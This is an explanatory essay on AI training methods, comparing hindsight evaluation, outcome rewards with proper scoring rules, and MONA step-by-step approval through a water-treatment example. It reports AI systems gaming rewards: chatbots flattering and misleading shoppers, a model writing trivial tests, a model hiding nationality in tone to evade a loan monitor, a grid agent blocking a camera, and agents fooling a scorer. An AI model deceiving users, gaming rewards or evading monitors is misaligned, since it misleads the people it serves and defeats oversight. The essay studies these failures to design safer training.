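
They trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The table gives the shopping results for Llama 2, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

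| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

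Chatbots trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings, but their customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told him that all three televisions could, although its table had no 3D information for the cheapest. The chatbot trained with hindsight told him that this information was missing and recommended the cheaper of the two that certainly could.

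The simulator didn't have to be very good. When the researchers replaced the large model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit under reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person shopped with one of them, rated it, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

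| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when judging this kind of shopping advice. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, the purchases were imaginary, and people chose from a short list of questions with prepared answers. They also learned the outcome within minutes, while the results of most advice take longer to appear.

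### When waiting doesn't help

Some consequences appear too late for an evaluator to see them before judging. Liang and colleagues prove that judgements in hindsight approach the ideal as the evaluator sees consequences further into the future, but the guarantee improves slowly if she cares about the distant future. Suppose each year's consequences count 5% less than the previous year's. After two years of watching, up to 0.95², or 90%, of the value at stake may still be undecided. After ten years, up to 60% may still be undecided.

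A simulator can simulate outcomes decades ahead, but it can only show harm that it has the information to predict. In the shop, it only had to determine whether a product had a listed feature. To simulate Plan A, it would need data on what the old pipes are made of and how the new water affects them. Without that data it would show clean water, and the official might become even more confident in the plan. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

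The method looks more promising if the system that wrote Plan A has learned about the pipes. A simulator built from the same model might then show the lead that the plan left out, giving the official some of the information that informed oversight requires.

Another problem with waiting for real outcomes is that people have to live through them. A low score after three years would discourage similar plans, but people would already have drunk the water. If the city had lost the ability to run its pumps by hand, the official might be unable to act on her low score. And if a system had taken control of the scores, her later judgement would have no effect on it.

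Finally, the outcome that people see may be incomplete. In one failure reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Two models had such racks, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told him that only the $950 model had them. He bought it and the racks were adjustable, so the outcome didn't show him that he had paid $180 more than necessary. Evaluators in that version saw only how the purchased product turned out, and they would have needed information about the other products to notice the mistake.

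### Are outcomes harder to game than approval?

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should reward outcomes wherever they can observe them. They would judge a business plan by whether it produces a working business, and medical advice by the patient's health. Flattery can win a person's approval without changing the outcome, so a system rewarded for outcomes can exploit only the gap between the outcome and its measurement, which they consider narrower.

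They suggest narrowing that gap further by choosing the measure before the system answers, and by using proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose the system must state the probability p that Plan A will push lead above the legal limit. It later loses (1 − p)² points if lead exceeds the limit and p² if it doesn't. If its own estimate is 30%, it expects to lose 0.21 points by reporting 30% and 0.27 by reporting a reassuring 5%.

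This argument is convincing when the system has no influence over the measurement. But a system that helps decide where the city samples its water could lower the recorded lead without changing the water. Kazeev and Phan offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of reward, and they acknowledge that scarce feedback and gaming remain open problems.

Kazeev and Phan also warn that rewarding outcomes can teach a system to lie for people's benefit. If a doctor exaggerates how well a treatment works, the patient may take it more reliably and recover, and the exaggeration then scores better than the truth. They would therefore make honesty a fixed limit that no good outcome can outweigh. But enforcing that limit requires detecting the lie, and people are less likely to look for one when the outcome is good.

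### Crediting a step only with what people expect of it

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, training favours the step with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

A step can therefore earn credit by making a later score easier to win, even if nobody would have approved of it for that purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose replacing all the later rewards with a forecast. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Training favours the step with the highest value of

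rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to.

Suppose the water system works in two steps. First it chooses which pipes a laboratory will test with the new water. Then it proposes a plan, which the official scores using the laboratory's results. If the laboratory tests only new pipes, Plan A passes and gets a 9. If it tests old pipes as well, Plan A fails and gets a 1, so the system's best option is Plan B, which gets a 7. The official slightly prefers the more thorough tests, so he scores the first step slightly higher when the system includes old pipes.

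| Pipes tested | Official's score for the first step | Best score at the second step | Credit for the first step, ordinary training (γ = 1) | Credit for the first step, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new | 6 | 7 | 13 | **6** |
| New only | 5 | 9 | **14** | 5 |

Ordinary training teaches the system to test only new pipes, because this makes the 9 possible. MONA teaches it to test both kinds, which reveals Plan A's flaw, so Plan B wins. The official only has to think that a thorough test is somewhat more useful, and she doesn't have to suspect a trick or know about lead.

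If she preferred the cheaper tests and scored them 7 instead of 5, a system trained with MONA would favour them too, and MONA wouldn't prevent Plan A. MONA removes the system's reason to take a step just to raise a later score, but it doesn't correct her opinion of a single step, so the system still gains by persuading her that the present step is good. MONA separates a step from the scores of later steps, whereas decoupled approval separates the action a system takes from the action the evaluator judges.

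### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but the scoring ignored whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times. The model's behaviour was not entirely natural, because they had instructed it to act as a bad programmer. Without that instruction, it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

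The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time, so the model would get more reward if it could include nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor noticing.

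Under ordinary training, the model learned to do this through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, without mentioning nationality. The monitor almost never penalised the model, yet it scored higher than it could have without the forbidden information. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as an honest model could, and changing the nationality made no difference.

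In the third task, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole on a small grid. A camera monitored the hole and ended the task when a block went in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then put both into the hole for double the reward. With accurate approval, the agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

These tasks show that MONA can prevent an exploit that people don't detect, which penalties can't do. But the researchers designed each task so that the exploit needed at least two steps. In the programming task, a model could also cheat in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and MONA would not prevent that. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for someone to judge.

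### What happens when hindsight enters the approval?

Showing the official what each step leads to may improve her forecasts, but it can also bring back the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. To score a rewritten application, they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval. Although the training was still short-sighted, the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy's decisions responded to it.

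The two remedies therefore interfere with each other. In their reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues argue that telling users what they want to hear is a problem within a single step, and that evaluating that step better is a safer remedy than hindsight. Liang and colleagues' results do show hindsight working on such a problem, which MONA can't fix. But their shopping chatbot couldn't control the simulator or what the evaluator would later see. As systems gain that control, hindsight gives them more to exploit.

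Farquhar and colleagues compare several ways an overseer can decide how much to approve of a step. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe.

| How she judges the step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines how she would finish the task herself | Rejects good steps that she couldn't build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the system continues | Overlooks merits and harms she can't foresee |
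| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulation | The system can nudge her into completing an exploit |
| Lets the system finish in a simulation | Exploits that work in the simulation earn approval |
| Lets the system finish in reality | The same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

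The methods lower in the table let the system use better strategies that people wouldn't have recognised, but also worse ones. The researchers expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

### What does step-by-step approval cost?

Professional players at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. An overseer scoring each move in advance would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it, even though it was brilliant. In Go, the final result measures success perfectly, so there was no reason to risk losing such moves by scoring them in advance. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for cases where people trust neither the outcome measure nor their ability to catch every exploit.

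A system trained this way can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the approval for each chess move exactly matches how well a grandmaster would do if she took over afterwards. The system compares all the legal moves, including the one she would have played, so it does at least as well as she would. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in general, and also that perfect forecasts would lead to the best possible play. But a real overseer's forecasts are estimates, so she may give no credit to a move whose strength depends on positions she misjudges.

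Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, is limited in a similar way. If there are ten excellent plans, and Arthur can recognise nine of them but his overseer Hugh only four, Arthur will find at most four worth taking. The grid experiment gives some support to Christiano's claim that poor oversight would make such an agent half-hearted rather than dangerous. When the researchers added a lot of random error to the approval, the most short-sighted agent tended to fail at pushing the block into the hole, but it didn't start blocking the camera. However, random error is easier to handle than consistent error like the water official's.

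MONA changes only what training rewards, so it doesn't resolve Christiano's three worries: that Hugh may approve of what he doesn't understand, that goals may arise inside the agent, and that small steps he approves of may add up to behaviour he wouldn't approve of. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still pursue a long exploit because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. It could also find one by accident if a step that scores well on its own makes a later exploit possible.

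A sceptic of Christiano's training methods revisited the idea in 2026 and identified two obstacles. The first is the number of plans to judge. A person going about their day considers several a second, and a capable agent would consider far more than Hugh or any other overseer could inspect, so the agent needs a learned stand-in for Hugh. The second is that nobody knows what the agent will do where the stand-in's judgements differ from Hugh's.

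The other obstacle is that judging each step limits what the agent can do. If Hugh only rates finished results, he can learn from seeing whether an invention works. If his stand-in has to approve each idea while the agent is thinking, the agent can't get far with an idea that Hugh wouldn't understand. This could exclude most of the useful ideas if the agent is supposed to invent new technology.

The same sceptic still thinks the central idea is worth saving, because something like it seems to work in people. Someone who takes pride in his honesty may long for the approval of a person he admires, yet refuse to win it by a trick. He imagines what that person would think of the trick now, and isn't tempted by the chance to fool them later. This shows that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time, but it doesn't show how to build one. A commenter also pointed out that imagined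 approval has no obvious way to correct itself when it differs from what is good.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix exploits before the exploits caused catastrophic harm. In the later Hugging Face incident, agents spent days working together on ways to fool a scorer. The incident weakens the case for waiting to use MONA, though it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the agents' behavior.

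### Which harms would each remedy catch?

The city could wait three years and include lead tests when it scores its AI system's plans, or it could score each step before anyone acts on it. The results depend on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Judging after three years | Judging each step in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Old pipes leach lead | Reveals it, after people have drunk the water | Reveals it only if the official foresees it |
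| The plan exaggerates its savings | The accounts reveal it | Misses it if the text convinces her |
| The system chooses tests that make its plan look safe | May reward it for doing so | Gives it no credit for the later score |
| Nobody can work the pumps by hand any more | May reveal it too late to reverse | Reveals it only if she sees where the change leads |
| The plan contains another city's confidential figures, and nobody traces them | Misses it | Misses it |

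MONA is a poor fit for Plan A because the plan is a single answer, and the official likes it for reasons unrelated to any earlier step. Judging later works better if someone tests the right taps and the city can accept the damage in the meantime.

The city can partly combine the remedies. The official could study what happened in other cities that changed their water treatment, and use what she learns to score each new step in advance. Her scores would then draw on real outcomes, while the system would gain nothing by influencing the outcome of its own plan. But this helps only with harms that resemble earlier ones.

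Some harms stay hidden even when people judge later. Suppose a plan leaves a by-product in the water that no chemist has reason to suspect, and it causes ten extra cancers a year in a region that normally has 2,000. The yearly number varies by about 45 (√2,000) through chance. Even if the city knew the normal rate exactly, the extra cases would take about 80 years to reach twice the typical random variation in the running total.

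The official would therefore give this plan and a harmless version of it the same score in advance, and almost certainly the same score three years later. No weighting of the early and late scores can separate the versions, so training would not favor the harmless one. Better measurement could change that. If 100 such regions adopted the plan and pooled their records, they would see about 1,000 extra cases in a single year, against a typical variation of about 450, which is enough to make someone look for the cause.
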